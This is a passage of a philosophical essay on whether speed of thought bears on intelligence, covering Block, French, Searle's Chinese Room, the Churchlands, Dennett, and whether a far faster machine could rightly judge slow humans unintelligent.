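Block's main example is Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Jones's moves echo other people's intelligence. But Block says in a note that the look-up machine would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no one's intelligence to echo. For him, the main problem is that its processing is too simple and lacks a certain "richness". He admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but he thinks he doesn't have to, because you can reject a definition of life that implies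 paper clips are alive without having a better one.

That seems right for paper clips. But one of the design choices that separated the Martians from humans in 1978 was the use of a large memory to save computation, and the look-up machine takes this to the extreme by relying on memory alone. Block counts a Martian with a very good memory as intelligent and the look-up machine as unintelligent, but he doesn't say how far a mind can replace computation with memory before it stops being intelligent.

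McDermott supposes that scientists one day write a program that models a human mind well. Another program could work out its replies in advance and store them, step by step, until only a table was left. No team of programmers would have to think up the replies. The table would be an optimised version of the original program, so anyone who credited the original with a mind would need a reason to deny one to the table. McDermott thinks people go wrong because they look at the tiny search routine and ignore the enormous table. He claims only that his argument makes the machine harder to dismiss out of hand. It doesn't show that the machine is intelligent, because one could answer that the thinking took place when the table was computed and that looking up replies afterwards isn't thinking.

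Block asks himself what he would say if people turned out to work like the look-up machine. If look-up is unintelligent whoever does it, then people would be unintelligent too. Block writes that he isn't very sure. He mentions the possibility that "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing humans do, in which case the machine would be intelligent after all. In a note he leans the other way and says he would argue that look-up falls below a minimum that the word requires. He can reasonably say that the case is imaginary, since the evidence is overwhelming that people don't work by look-up. But his answer still matters, because only the one in the note makes his complaint fully independent of likeness to us, and so free of chauvinism.

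An imaginary critic in Block's paper restates the complaint, saying that the machine may lack intelligence but people lack its "shmintelligence", and asking who is to say which is better. Block answers that he is relying on the machine's lack of richness, not on just any difference between it and us.

A fast machine could try the same defence, saying that it objects to how people's minds work and not to their being different. It would then have to find a fault in how they work, and Block's arguments give it no reason to count slowness as one. If the machine were a sped-up copy of a human brain, it would find that people think the same way it does.

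### A test for seagulls

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French made the complaint about human standards in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. He imagines a large Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a thrown pebble does that. Neither is staying up, because clouds and balloons do that, or having wings and feathers, because penguins have them.

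In French's parable, the philosophers borrow Turing's idea. They track a seagull on one radar screen and a machine on another, and agree that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which. Aeroplanes, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail under close inspection, so the philosophers have a test for flying like a Nordic seagull. French thinks the Turing test is likewise a test for human intelligence, in particular the intelligence of someone who has lived in a human body and a human culture.

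The islanders go wrong because they have seen only one kind of flier. Turing had warned against a similar mistake when he replied to people who judged all possible machines by the ones they had seen. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English.

French supports his claim with questions that would expose a machine without showing that it thinks badly. A judge could ask how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. People more or less agree on such things, but they can't say why. The judge could also use timing. People recognise "butter" as a word slightly faster if they have just seen "bread". The judge could measure many such differences in a group of people beforehand, then check which of the two players shows the same pattern. So a fast machine would have to do more than wait thirty seconds over a sum, because it would also need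 to reproduce tiny variations in human reaction time that most people don't know they have. These variations help show whether something is human, but it is hard to see why intelligent beings in general should share them.

Turing's defenders usually say that he never offered a definition of intelligence. He declines to define "think" at the start of his 1950 paper, and he concedes that an intelligent machine might fail his test because it thinks differently from a human. Block also reads this concession as a retreat to the claim that passing is sufficient for intelligence. McDermott quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing said that asking whether machines could pass was "not the same" as asking whether they think, but near enough for the discussion. The defence fits most of what Turing wrote, but in the 1950 paper he also calls the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless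 to deserve discussion", and it is odd to offer a sufficient condition for something meaningless.

It also partly answers the seagull story. The islanders can safely say that anything that passes their test can fly, as long as they don't conclude that anything that fails it can't. French himself accepted that a machine that passed Turing's test would be intelligent, but he thought the test was so specific to humans that it was useless for detecting intelligence in general.

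Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot have used the same defence against the look-up machine. As McDermott reports their view, Turing needed his claim to be true only in the actual world, where nobody can build the table. McDermott agrees that Turing wasn't giving a definition, but he doesn't see what difference the other possible worlds make. The distinction does seem to matter, because a blood test can be reliable even if it would fail in some possible universe. But ELIZA's descendant actually fooled half the judges in Boston, so even as a practical test the game needs good judges and enough time.

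If passing is only a sufficient condition for intelligence, failing the test can't show that something isn't intelligent. If fast machines held their own imitation game, with one of themselves and a woman as the players, her slowness would give her away before she typed a letter. The judge could correctly conclude that she wasn't a fast machine, but would need another argument to conclude that she couldn't think.

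## Is speed part of intelligence? The dispute over the Chinese Room, 1980–1996

A fast judge might argue that the woman can't think because she is so slow. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether slowness is a good reason to deny that something thinks. Most of that argument concerns a thought experiment by John Searle, in which the slow thinker is a man in a room full of written symbols.

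### A room that answers in Chinese

Searle published the Chinese Room in 1980 as an argument against what he called *strong AI*, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. In the version he wrote for Scientific American (1990), he imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a set of rules. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions, and he puts together answers by following the rules, which identify the symbols only by their shapes. His answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of Chinese speakers" (Searle, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*), but he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

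According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle thought the most common reply was that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head while walking about outdoors, and still not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant.

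The man would be very slow. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski put the brain's processing rate at 10^15 operations a second (reported in Dennett, 1987, *Fast Thinking*). If the rules copied a Chinese speaker's brain at that level of detail, and the man carried out one operation a second, he would need about 32 million years for each second of the speaker's thinking. A cruder program would need fewer steps. Searle's own example was a program that answered questions about short stories, a much easier job than conversation. Still, nobody would live long enough to have a real conversation with the room.

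Suber thinks this slowness alone gives Searle's conclusion much of its appeal, because it is hard to see how something as slow as a post office could be intelligent. If speed doesn't matter to minds, he says, then Searle has misled his readers by changing an irrelevant variable. Douglas Hofstadter and Dennett had made a similar complaint in *The Mind's I*, a 1981 anthology that reprints Searle's paper with a commentary. They compare the story to a device with several knobs. One controls how fast the person inside works, and Searle set it very low. Others control what the simulation consists of and how closely it follows the brain, and Searle moved those too. So a reader who feels sure that the room understands nothing can't tell from the story alone how much of that feeling comes from the slowness.

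Searle thinks the room understands nothing because it only follows rules, and he would say the same of a computer that ran the program in a second. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, report that he called speed strictly irrelevant, and they sum up his view as "A slow thinker should still be a real thinker." By that principle, a fast machine couldn't dismiss people for being slow.

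### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American* with a parallel story about light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who objects that electricity and magnetism are forces, and that forces alone can't amount to luminance, the essential property of light. To prove it, the critic has a man pump a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory the magnet gives off electromagnetic waves, so the room should be lit, but it stays pitch-black.

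Maxwell's natural reply is that the man pumps far too slowly, by a factor of about 10^15. The critic answers impatiently that frequency has nothing to do with it, since the room already contains everything that Maxwell's theory requires. Maxwell could then insist that the room really is full of light, of a kind too feeble for human eyes. The Churchlands think this would be correct but that people in the 1860s would have laughed at it. (By coincidence, 10^15 is also the factor by which the man in the Chinese Room falls behind a brain, on Sejnowski's estimate.)

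The Churchlands' story makes a good case that failing to notice understanding in a slow system is weak evidence that it has none. If the man pumps once a second, each wave is 300,000 kilometres long, about three-quarters of the way to the Moon, and no eye could detect it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 1997 that Searle had slowed the computations so far that people no longer think of them as understanding, because understanding is usually much faster.

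The same story also shows how a fast mind could misjudge slow ones. Multiplying the frequency of visible light by a million gives the frequency of gamma rays. A creature that could see only gamma rays would find a sunny kitchen completely dark, but it would be wrong to conclude that the people cooking there had no light to see by.

However, the analogy doesn't show that speed is irrelevant to thought. A wave's frequency affects what the wave can do as well as whether anyone sees it. Visible light can change the shape of a molecule in the retina, but the waves from the magnet can't, however long the man pumps. Slow thinking might likewise be the same kind of process as fast thinking but lack some of its effects. The Churchlands don't need to settle this, because they only want to show that Searle can't know from his intuition about the room that symbols and rules are never enough for understanding.

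The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They think step-by-step symbol handling is the wrong method, and part of their evidence is about speed. By the early 1980s, programs that simulated how people recognise objects took far longer than a real visual system, even though signals travel roughly a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. The Churchlands attribute the brain's advantage to its handling millions of signals at once. On this view, the programs were slow because they used a bad method.

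### "Fast Thinking"

Dennett gave speed a much larger role than the Churchlands did. He begins *Fast Thinking* by separating two claims that he thinks Searle's readers confuse. Searle's claim, which Dennett labels (S), is that no program by itself could give anything a mind. Dennett's alternative, (D), is that nobody could program an electronic digital computer to control "the swift, intelligent, intentional activity exhibited by normal human beings." A computer could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind if (S) is true, but if (D) is true, no such computer will ever behave like a person, perhaps simply because it is too slow. Dennett rejects (S) as incoherent and thinks there is a reasonable case for (D), though he isn't convinced it is true.

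Dennett builds the case from an objection to *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. The objection was that such beings couldn't have brains, because on a flat surface you can't connect every pair among even five points without two wires crossing. He answers that signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore have any pattern of connections, but the waiting would make it slower.

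Dennett says this matters because speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is changing around it in time to look after itself is not "practically intelligent", however complex it is. He adds that only relative speed counts. In a universe where the events that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down a hundred times and lose nothing, but in our universe it would be "worse than moronic".

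Suppose someone throws a ball to one of these slow beings. In its own world the ball takes 100 seconds to arrive, long enough for the being to do one second's worth of human thinking and catch it. In our world the same throw takes one second, so the being does only a hundredth of a second's worth of thinking, and the ball hits it before it notices anything. Its brain works the same way in both cases, and only the speed of the ball differs.

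Dennett then applies the point to hardware. An ordinary computer of the 1980s did one thing at a time. It could in principle compute anything any other computer could, but tasks such as recognising patterns or searching a memory would take it far too long, even if its signals travelled at the speed of light over microscopic distances. Only a machine that did a huge number of things at once, as the brain does, could do them fast enough.

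Dennett offers a speculative reason why a parallel electronic machine might not outpace the brain, even though electronic parts are faster than nerves. Each neuron may be a tiny computer that uses the molecules inside it to work out its response. A chip that modelled those molecules would be bigger than they are, and might be too slow to keep up with them. He compares this to the weather, which the largest computers of his day couldn't simulate quickly enough for useful forecasts, even where scientists knew the equations. But he reports that the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás saw no way for a neuron to benefit from the speed of its molecules, because their signals would have to spread and grow before they could affect its output, which would use up all the time saved. Dennett concedes that the molecular argument is "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn."

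Dennett's most relevant example for the fast-mind problem involves two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower than the other. The slow one might consist of beer cans tied together with string. Only the fast machine can steer a body through the real world, and Dennett says that for this reason we may call it "literally a mind" while "withholding that honorific from its slow twin." He doesn't think any special effect appears above a certain speed, since the beer cans could steer a body too if it made sense to slow down the outside world enough.

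It isn't clear that Dennett is justified in moving from "practically intelligent" to "literally a mind". A weather calculation that finishes a week late is useless as a forecast, but it may still be correct, and a meteorologist could learn from it. Dennett similarly writes that if digital computers turned out to be too slow to act as real intelligences in our world, this would not undercut AI researchers' claim to have "uncovered the essence of mentality." A program could then have that essence and still run too slowly to be useful. This seems to conflict with his remark that speed is of the essence, unless he meant that speed is essential to coping with the world and not to having a mind.

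His example of Parkinson's disease raises the same doubt. He asks whether some patients are demented or whether their brains are "just terribly slowed down but otherwise normal". The condition is crippling either way, as he observes, but a patient's doctor and family would want to know which it was, because a slowed patient might still give a sensible answer if they waited for it.

Searle thought the whole chapter missed his point. In December 1995 he and Dennett quarrelled in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books. Dennett complained that *Fast Thinking* had quoted Searle's three premises and shown all three to be false, and that Searle had never replied in detail. Searle said he had just reread it and found no serious attempt to attack them. He accused Dennett of presupposing behaviourism, by which he meant the view that anything behaving as if it had mental states must have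 them. This criticism applies to the example of the two machines, because Dennett calls only one of them a mind and bases that judgement on what it can do in the world. Dennett had already answered in the chapter that "behaviour" in his sense includes whatever outsiders can observe inside a system, and that this is also all science explains about hurricanes or gall bladders.

### Dennett's bet in 2026

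Dennett was willing to bet on (D), even though he had called his molecular argument very likely forlorn. If he ever saw something moving around in the world with the quick cleverness of C3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, he would bet "a considerable sum" that an organic brain was controlling it, "locally or remotely". Since the brain could be remote, a robot that a person steered from another room would win him the bet.

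Part of his case concerned computing power. Sejnowski's figure of 10^15 operations a second was about a hundred thousand times what the parallel machines of 1987 could do. The cost of a given amount of computing had fallen by the same factor in the previous 35 years, so the gap would close in another 35 if the trend held. Sejnowski suspected that electronics couldn't get that far and that engineers would have to switch to computing with light. But the trend roughly held. In 2022, 35 years later, Nvidia brought out the H100, an electronic chip rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that language models use. These operations aren't the same as whatever neurons do, so the chip doesn't match a brain in any strict sense, but it does show that Sejnowski was too pessimistic about electronics.

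Programs on such chips now do several of the things that Dennett thought might need a brain. Language models hold conversations at a normal pace, and driverless cars find their way through traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosopher Paul Thagard cited driverless cars as a refutation of the Chinese Room as early as 2013. Searle would say that the car understands nothing, so these cars don't refute him. They are much better evidence against (D), because a car has to see and react in time, and does so without an organic brain.

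A chatbot has no body, however, and a driverless car can't converse much, so neither settles the bet as Dennett worded it. Still, few people who had seen both would take his side. If he had been right, the fast-mind problem would have been less interesting, because electronic machines couldn't have caught up with people, let alone become a million times faster.

### The argument in reverse

Suppose someone dismisses the beer cans because they are so slow. We can turn the reason around:

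1. We deny intelligence to a system because it is far slower than we are.
2. If that reason is good, then a machine that is faster than us by the same factor may deny intelligence to us for the same reason.
3. We are intelligent.
4. So the reason is bad.

The argument is valid if "may deny" in step 2 means that the machine would be correct, but not if it means only that nobody could blame it. It doesn't follow that the beer cans are intelligent, only that being slower than us is no reason to deny it. There may be other reasons, and Searle and the Churchlands each named something besides slowness that they thought was wrong with the Chinese Room.

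The beer cans in Dennett's example are a million times slower than their twin, and the machine in the fast-mind problem is a million times faster than us, so the factors match. They don't match so well for the Chinese Room. We are 10^15 times faster than the man in the room, and a machine that much faster than us would have to do a second's thinking in 10^-15 seconds. Light travels 0.3 thousandths of a millimetre in that time, which is less than the width of most bacteria, so no machine of useful size could do it. Someone who therefore claims that a factor of 10^15 rules out intelligence while a factor of a million doesn't has to explain where the line falls, and "far slower than we are" doesn't explain that.

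A fast machine might also refuse to grant step 3, since whether people are intelligent is what is in dispute. It could accept the first two steps and conclude that people are not intelligent. *Xenology*, a book on the scientific study of extraterrestrial life, goes some way toward this conclusion. It ranks minds by how much information they process for their weight, and suggests that next to the highest minds we might be like an amoeba crawling across a form in a library. But if a still faster machine is possible, the same reason would count against the first machine, which presumably thinks of itself as intelligent. Only the fastest possible mind could use the reason without facing this problem.

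It is unclear who first published the reversal. Block's slow beings of 1978, who can follow us only in slowed-down films, come close, but Block doesn't have them or anyone else reverse the complaint. Suber asked in 1989 whether minds need a minimum speed, but didn't consider how a faster mind would judge a slower one. Pinker ends his discussion of Searle with a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat. That reversal has the same form but concerns material instead of speed.

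The nearest thing to it is a sentence in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article. It says that if we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, this would seem to show nothing about our own "slow-poke ability" to understand the languages we speak. The spring 2015 version didn't contain the sentence, so it was added later. The sentence states the conclusion we would want but doesn't argue for it, and it concerns understanding rather than intelligence.

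### Accepting the slow system

The simplest response to the reversal is to accept that a slow system can be intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin took roughly this position in a 1989 paper that discusses an imaginary computer made of water buckets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The article adds that Searle's claim was about understanding, which is different from being quick-witted.

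This response has strange consequences, which Suber follows further than most. He imagines copying the exchanges in a brain by carrying pennies at walking pace between pails that are light years apart. If minds have no minimum speed, this arrangement could be intelligent, even though a single exchange would take far longer than the human species has existed. Much of nature would then be a candidate for intelligence too, since its parts constantly exchange signals. But Suber thinks we needn't treat swamps and rainstorms as minds, because only a tiny fraction of possible patterns of exchange would amount to one.

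Anyone who can't accept that pails of pennies could have a mind could look for an absolute minimum speed instead. Suber distinguishes the *external* speed a creature needs to survive in its surroundings from the *internal* speed a system might need to have a mind at all. If a mind ceases when its parts exchange signals too slowly, the pails of pennies might be mindless, but people would still have minds however fast the machines became, because people are above the minimum. The reversal is no objection to this view, because the view doesn't judge anyone's speed against anyone else's. But nobody has found such a minimum, and Suber doesn't claim that there is one. He asks whether a constant of nature or something like the distance between the parts would set it, and leaves the question open.

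Critics of Searle who accept that a slow mind can be intelligent can still argue, as Pinker does, that the room's slowness makes our intuitions about it unreliable. But they can't argue that the man's slowness makes the room unintelligent while a fast computer running the same program is intelligent. Several critics in the 1980s and 1990s appealed to the room's speed, so we should check which of these arguments each one made.

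### Judging by the surroundings

Dennett's view offers a different way out, because he assesses a slow system by whether it can steer a body through the world, not by comparing it with the judge. The beer cans can't do this, and they still couldn't if humans had never existed, so Step 1 misstates his reason. People can do it, and a machine that thinks a million times faster doesn't make them any worse at it. On this view, a fast machine would be wrong to dismiss people merely for being slower than itself.

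Whether speed is part of intelligence depends on the deadlines a mind has to meet. Suppose a person and a machine do a task by the same 1,000 steps of thinking and reach the same answer. The person does 100 steps a second and needs 10 seconds. The machine is a million times faster and needs 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).

| Deadline | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | Finishes with 50 seconds to spare | Finishes with almost the whole minute to spare |
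| One millisecond | Has done a tenth of the first step | Finishes with 99% of the time to spare |
| One microsecond | Has barely started | Has done 100 of the 1,000 steps |

If the deadline is a minute, both the person and the machine are intelligent for this task, but if it is a millisecond, only the machine is. A millisecond is as long for the machine as a quarter of an hour is for us. Neither can meet a deadline of a microsecond, so the machine isn't intelligent at every speed either. The machine will pass and the person will fail at any deadline between 10 microseconds and 10 seconds, so a judge who wanted the person to fail would only need to choose one in that range.

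A creature's own needs, rather than its judge, should decide which deadlines count. If the judge decided, Dennett's view would turn back into the one that the reversal refutes, because a fast judge would naturally pick deadlines that suit fast minds. A person has to get out of the way of a bus within a second or two and answer a letter within a week or so, but little in ordinary life requires a decision within a millisecond. Judged by their own needs, people are intelligent, and the slow beings in Dennett's slow universe are intelligent there too.

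The Chinese Room doesn't have to eat or avoid buses, and the only people who want anything from it are those who pass in the questions. The room fails if they are in a hurry, but if they were content to wait 32 million years for a reply, Dennett would have trouble naming a deadline it had missed.

People also meet very short deadlines by thinking ahead. A driver can't decide whether to inflate an airbag in the few hundredths of a second available in a crash. Human beings still solved this problem, because engineers worked out years earlier what should happen and built a device to do it. A test with a one-millisecond limit wouldn't measure this ability unless people could use what they had made beforehand.

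The answer based on needs is less reassuring once fast machines and people share the same surroundings. Suppose machines took over a city's streets and changed the traffic lights every millisecond. Pedestrians could no longer cross, and by Dennett's standard they would have become less intelligent overnight, though nothing in their heads had changed. Dennett could accept this, since he says much the same about a slow intelligence moved into our universe. But it seems more natural to say that the pedestrians were as clever as before and that the machines had made the streets impossible to cross. If so, Dennett's standard measures how well a mind fits its surroundings, and the machines would have made people fit badly without discovering any defect in their minds.

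Dennett himself remarked in 1996 on our tendency to judge minds by human pace. His standard is better than comparing everyone with the judge. It explains why some verdicts about slowness are correct, such as that the beer cans couldn't drive a car, but it doesn't support the further claim that they couldn't think.

### Intelligent at what pace?

One could also say that "intelligent" is incomplete until someone states a pace, just as "far" is incomplete until someone says from where. Step 3 and the machine's denial in step 2 could then both be true, because they would be about different paces, and the reversal would fail.

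This is tidy, and it fits some of the ways we ordinarily talk. A chess player can be brilliant when she has two hours for her moves and mediocre when she has three minutes, and we don't feel we have to choose between the two descriptions. An employer hiring an air traffic controller is right to ask for good decisions at a certain pace.

But when we call people intelligent, we are often interested in the quality of their thought, and then stating a pace adds nothing. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People call him intelligent because of what he worked out, and they would have thought no less of the proof if it had taken him nine years.

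We could specify speed only where it helps, as when we say that a person is a good chess player at three minutes a game or a safe driver at 60 miles an hour. A fast machine could then report accurately that people can't do 1,000 steps of reasoning in a millisecond, and people could agree. If the machine concluded from this that people were unintelligent, it would need to explain what it meant by the word, since both sides would already agree about the timing.

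## What a word means when it is defined by one's own kind

Suppose the woman who asked about the train to Leeds says that humans are intelligent, and the machine answers that they aren't. They already agree about how fast each thinks, so what are they disagreeing about?

Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, describes a test, taken from the philosopher David Chalmers, for whether a dispute is only about a word. The two sides stop using the disputed word and check whether they can still find a sentence to disagree about. They still have a real disagreement if the machine claims that people could never follow its proofs, however long they had, and the woman thinks they could. If the machine can add only timings, which she already accepts, the dispute was only about the word.

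Boyle finds disputes of this type throughout the study of animals and machines. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, helped by a move that commentators thought no human would have played. Many people called the move creative, but sceptics objected that AlphaGo couldn't cope with even a minor variant of Go, and that creativity requires a more general understanding. An optimist could reply that creativity doesn't require this. Both sides know what the program did, but they differ over what "creative" requires. Boyle doubts that many of these disputes are wholly verbal, because people who use a word differently often want it for different purposes.

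The woman and the machine could mean at least four things by "intelligent," and the machine's denial is true under some of those meanings and false under others.

### "At my pace"

Words such as "I" and "here" are *indexicals*, words whose reference depends on who uses them and where. If a man in Cork says "It's raining here" and his sister in Cairo says "It isn't raining here", both can be right. "Intelligent" would work in a similar way if it meant "able to think well at my pace". The woman and the machine would then both be right, without contradicting each other.

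Chauvinism in Block's sense requires a false verdict, so neither of them is guilty of it yet. The machine becomes guilty if it forgets that it has defined "unintelligent" by its own kind. It might reason that people are unintelligent, that unintelligent things never have good reasons for their questions, and that it can therefore ignore this question. The first step is true only if "unintelligent" refers to speed of thought, and the second is plausible only if it refers to quality of thought.

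The English word "intelligent" doesn't seem to work like "here". If the sister says "I'm hungry", her brother can't report this as "She says I'm hungry", because "I" would now refer to him. But the woman can report the machine's opinion as "It says people aren't intelligent" without changing a word. The indexical meaning also gives odd results when a speaker's pace changes. Suppose that on Monday night an engineer speeds up a machine from k = 1,000 to k = 1,000,000. On Tuesday the machine is right to call its Monday self unintelligent, even though it was right to call itself intelligent on Monday and the quality of Monday's work hasn't changed.

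This is evidence only about English. Machines might have a word that does work like "here", but then "intelligent" would be a poor translation of it, and "able to keep up with me" would be better.

### "As humans do it"

Horsepower is the same unit whoever measures the engine. "Intelligent" would also have a fixed standard if it meant "able to do what actual human beings do, at about the pace at which they do it". The word "actual" ties the standard to people as they are, even when a machine calls something intelligent.

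In this sense of the word, the woman's claim is true almost by definition. If the machine uses the word as she does and denies the claim, it is as wrong as someone who says that horses have no horsepower. If it means something else, it is using a different word that sounds the same, and the two sides should agree on separate names.

Her win doesn't count for much, because she would have won just as easily if people were very bad at thinking. The definition is also chauvinistic, because it treats everyone else unfairly. It excludes the slow beings in Block's time-lapse example. If "about the pace" sets an upper limit as well as a lower one, it also excludes the machine for answering too soon, much as French's test for flying excluded aeroplanes. She could allow any pace from the human one upwards, but then she would need a reason other than "that's how we do it" for accepting faster minds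 and rejecting slower ones.

She would also have to decide which human performances set the standard. Buckner (2013), in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, argues that researchers who compare animals with people often choose this standard badly. His main example is the debate over whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees have some success responding to what a rival can see, but mostly fail when the task requires cooperation. Some researchers count this as a limited theory of mind. Sceptics such as the psychologist Daniel Povinelli require an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on that ability in most everyday dealings with each other.

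Buckner calls this mistake *anthropofabulation*. It combines two errors: setting the standard for a vague term at the human level, and exaggerating what humans normally do. In his notation, "ms" stands for the ability to represent a mental state at some unspecified level of reliability, "ms+" for typical human performance, and "ms++" for the best human performance. He grants that someone might defend ms+ as the standard, since some of these terms come from human psychology. The ms++ standard is harder to defend, because it excludes most of what people do as well as what chimpanzees do.

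Buckner recommends standards that researchers can apply fairly to both sides and that ordinary people typically meet. He draws on David Hume, who complained in 1739 that philosophers explained the mind by attributing to it thought too refined for animals, children and even "the common people in our own species". Buckner cites a review by the primatologist Christophe Boesch, which found that nearly all the comparisons of apes and humans it examined were unfair to the apes. Some experimenters tested children with their parents nearby and apes without theirs. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* extends the charge to critics of neural networks, who examine the machine's score closely but seldom ask how researchers obtained the human score.

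A fast machine could exaggerate its own performance in the same way. It might insist that a real thinker answers within a microsecond, and forget that it waits a day or two of its own time for a distant web page to load.

### Humans as the first sample

In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block distinguishes defining a word from defining the thing it refers to. Any English speaker can define the word "water" as the colourless, odourless, tasteless liquid in lakes and oceans, but defining water itself as H₂O requires chemical research. Block thinks Turing offered the first kind of definition, proposing a way to use the word "intelligent" without investigating what intelligence consists of.

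In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word like "water" gets its reference from samples. People point to the liquid in some lakes, and the word then covers whatever has the same underlying nature, even before anyone knows what that nature is. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagines a Twin Earth where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam holds that even then "water" referred only to H₂O when an Englishman used it, and only to XYZ when his double on Twin Earth did.

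"Intelligent" may work like this, with humans as the sample. It would then refer to whatever feature of people explains how they solve problems and make plans, and anything else with that feature would be intelligent too. The machine might have learned its own word from other fast machines instead. If a quite different feature explained how those machines solve problems, the woman and the machine would be like the Englishman and his double, and wouldn't contradict each other. But in the scenario, the woman and the machine do the same mental work. If the same feature explains that work in both, both words refer to that feature, and the machine is wrong about people even in its own language. It may not realise this, just as nobody in 1750 realised that water was H₂O.

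This conclusion would fail if speed were part of the feature. Gold is still gold at 1,000 degrees, although its atoms move faster than they do in a cold ring. But heat, another of Kripke's examples, depends on how fast molecules move, as does the pressure in Suber's balloon. Finding out whether thought is more like gold or heat takes investigation, and neither side can settle the question by choosing a definition.

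Block gives some reason to think intelligence is like gold. He separates *structural* kinds, such as water and tigers, whose members share a hidden composition, from *functional* kinds, such as mousetraps and genes, whose members do the same job. He thinks intelligence is functional, and that experiments can still reveal what the job is, as Mendelian genetics studied what genes do without describing their molecules. To show how little the material matters, he describes two versions of an AND gate, a device that gives an output only when both inputs are on. One uses switches and an electromagnet. In the other, a leashed cat strains hard enough to open a mouse's cage only if it sees two other mice. The cat is presumably slower than the magnet, but Block counts the two gates as computationally equivalent. If thinking consists of steps like these, performing them more slowly still produces the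 same thinking.

However, Block assumes here that what a gate does depends on its inputs and outputs, not on their timing. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, describes the kinds that psychologists study as "nodes in causal networks", so a feature would belong to a kind because of its causes and effects. Slow thinking has some different effects from fast thinking. For example, it can make a person miss a catch. Someone would still have to show that these effects matter for explaining how people reason.

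On this account, defining intelligence by pointing to humans is not chauvinistic in itself. Someone can learn the word "water" from a lake and correctly apply it to ice on a comet, which looks nothing like a lake. The human sample guarantees that people, or at least most of them, count as intelligent, but it doesn't exclude anyone else. The definition becomes chauvinistic if someone picks too narrow a shared feature, such as neurons, warm blood or a usual pace of thought. Choosing neurons leads back to the theory that only creatures with human brains feel pain, and a machine that made its own pace of thought part of the definition would make the same kind of mistake.

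The choice of feature depends partly on what the word is for. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* describes *natural kinds* as real groupings that people discover through inquiry. Boyle adopts the view that a category is a natural kind for a science if that science can't predict and explain as well without it, so different sciences can have different kinds. A psychologist of reasoning may need a category that includes both the woman and the machine, while an engineer designing controls that must react within a millisecond may need one that includes only the machine. If both call their category "intelligence", they will seem to contradict each other, which Boyle calls a *domain mismatch*. In an earlier talk, *Don't Ask* (2020), she argued that researchers can sensibly classify abilities only to serve some further interest.

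Buckner compares rival definitions by their *scope*, meaning how many things we can learn about from them, and their *power*, meaning how much we can learn about those things. He doesn't discuss speed, but a definition that required a pace of k = 1,000,000 would have little scope, because it would apply only to fast machines. It would mostly help to predict which deadlines they could meet. A definition that ignored pace would also apply to people, and would help to predict which problems a person or machine could solve.

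The things we call intelligent may also share no single underlying feature. Putnam mentions jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. If "intelligence" covers several things, people may have some and lack others, and "Are humans intelligent?" will have no simple answer. Antirealists such as Nelson Goodman deny that useful categories correspond to natural kinds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that they then have to explain why some categories are more useful than others. But since they agree that some are more useful, they could still criticise the machine for choosing a bad one.

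### "Strikes observers as intelligent"

Some concepts seem to depend on how things affect those who perceive them. The philosopher Mark Johnston called such concepts *response-dependent* in 1989, and colour is the usual example. On this account, a tomato is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal light. It is still red in a dark cupboard, because it would look red if someone opened the door. Similarly, one could call something intelligent if suitable observers would regard it as a thinker after getting to know it under suitable conditions.

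The outcome of the dispute then depends on who counts as a suitable observer. If each side means its own kind, the word is indexical again and they don't disagree. If both mean humans, the human standard applies again and the machine is wrong. But "suitable" could also cover any careful observer, human or machine, in which case the conditions matter more than the observer.

In *Realism and Response-Dependence* (1991), Philip Pettit argues that people work out what normal conditions are by comparing their judgements. If a coat looks black in the shop and blue outside, or two friends disagree about its colour, people look for something that interfered, such as a dim yellow lamp, and disregard what they saw under it. The machine could do the same. At first the woman seems to be a motionless, silent object. Then the machine records her, plays the recording back at its own pace, and hears a sensible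 question about trains. These impressions conflict, and the machine has good reason to distrust the first because it could detect so little under those conditions. If it refused to count recordings because a real thinker would impress it live, it would be building its own pace into its definition of "normal", which would be chauvinism.

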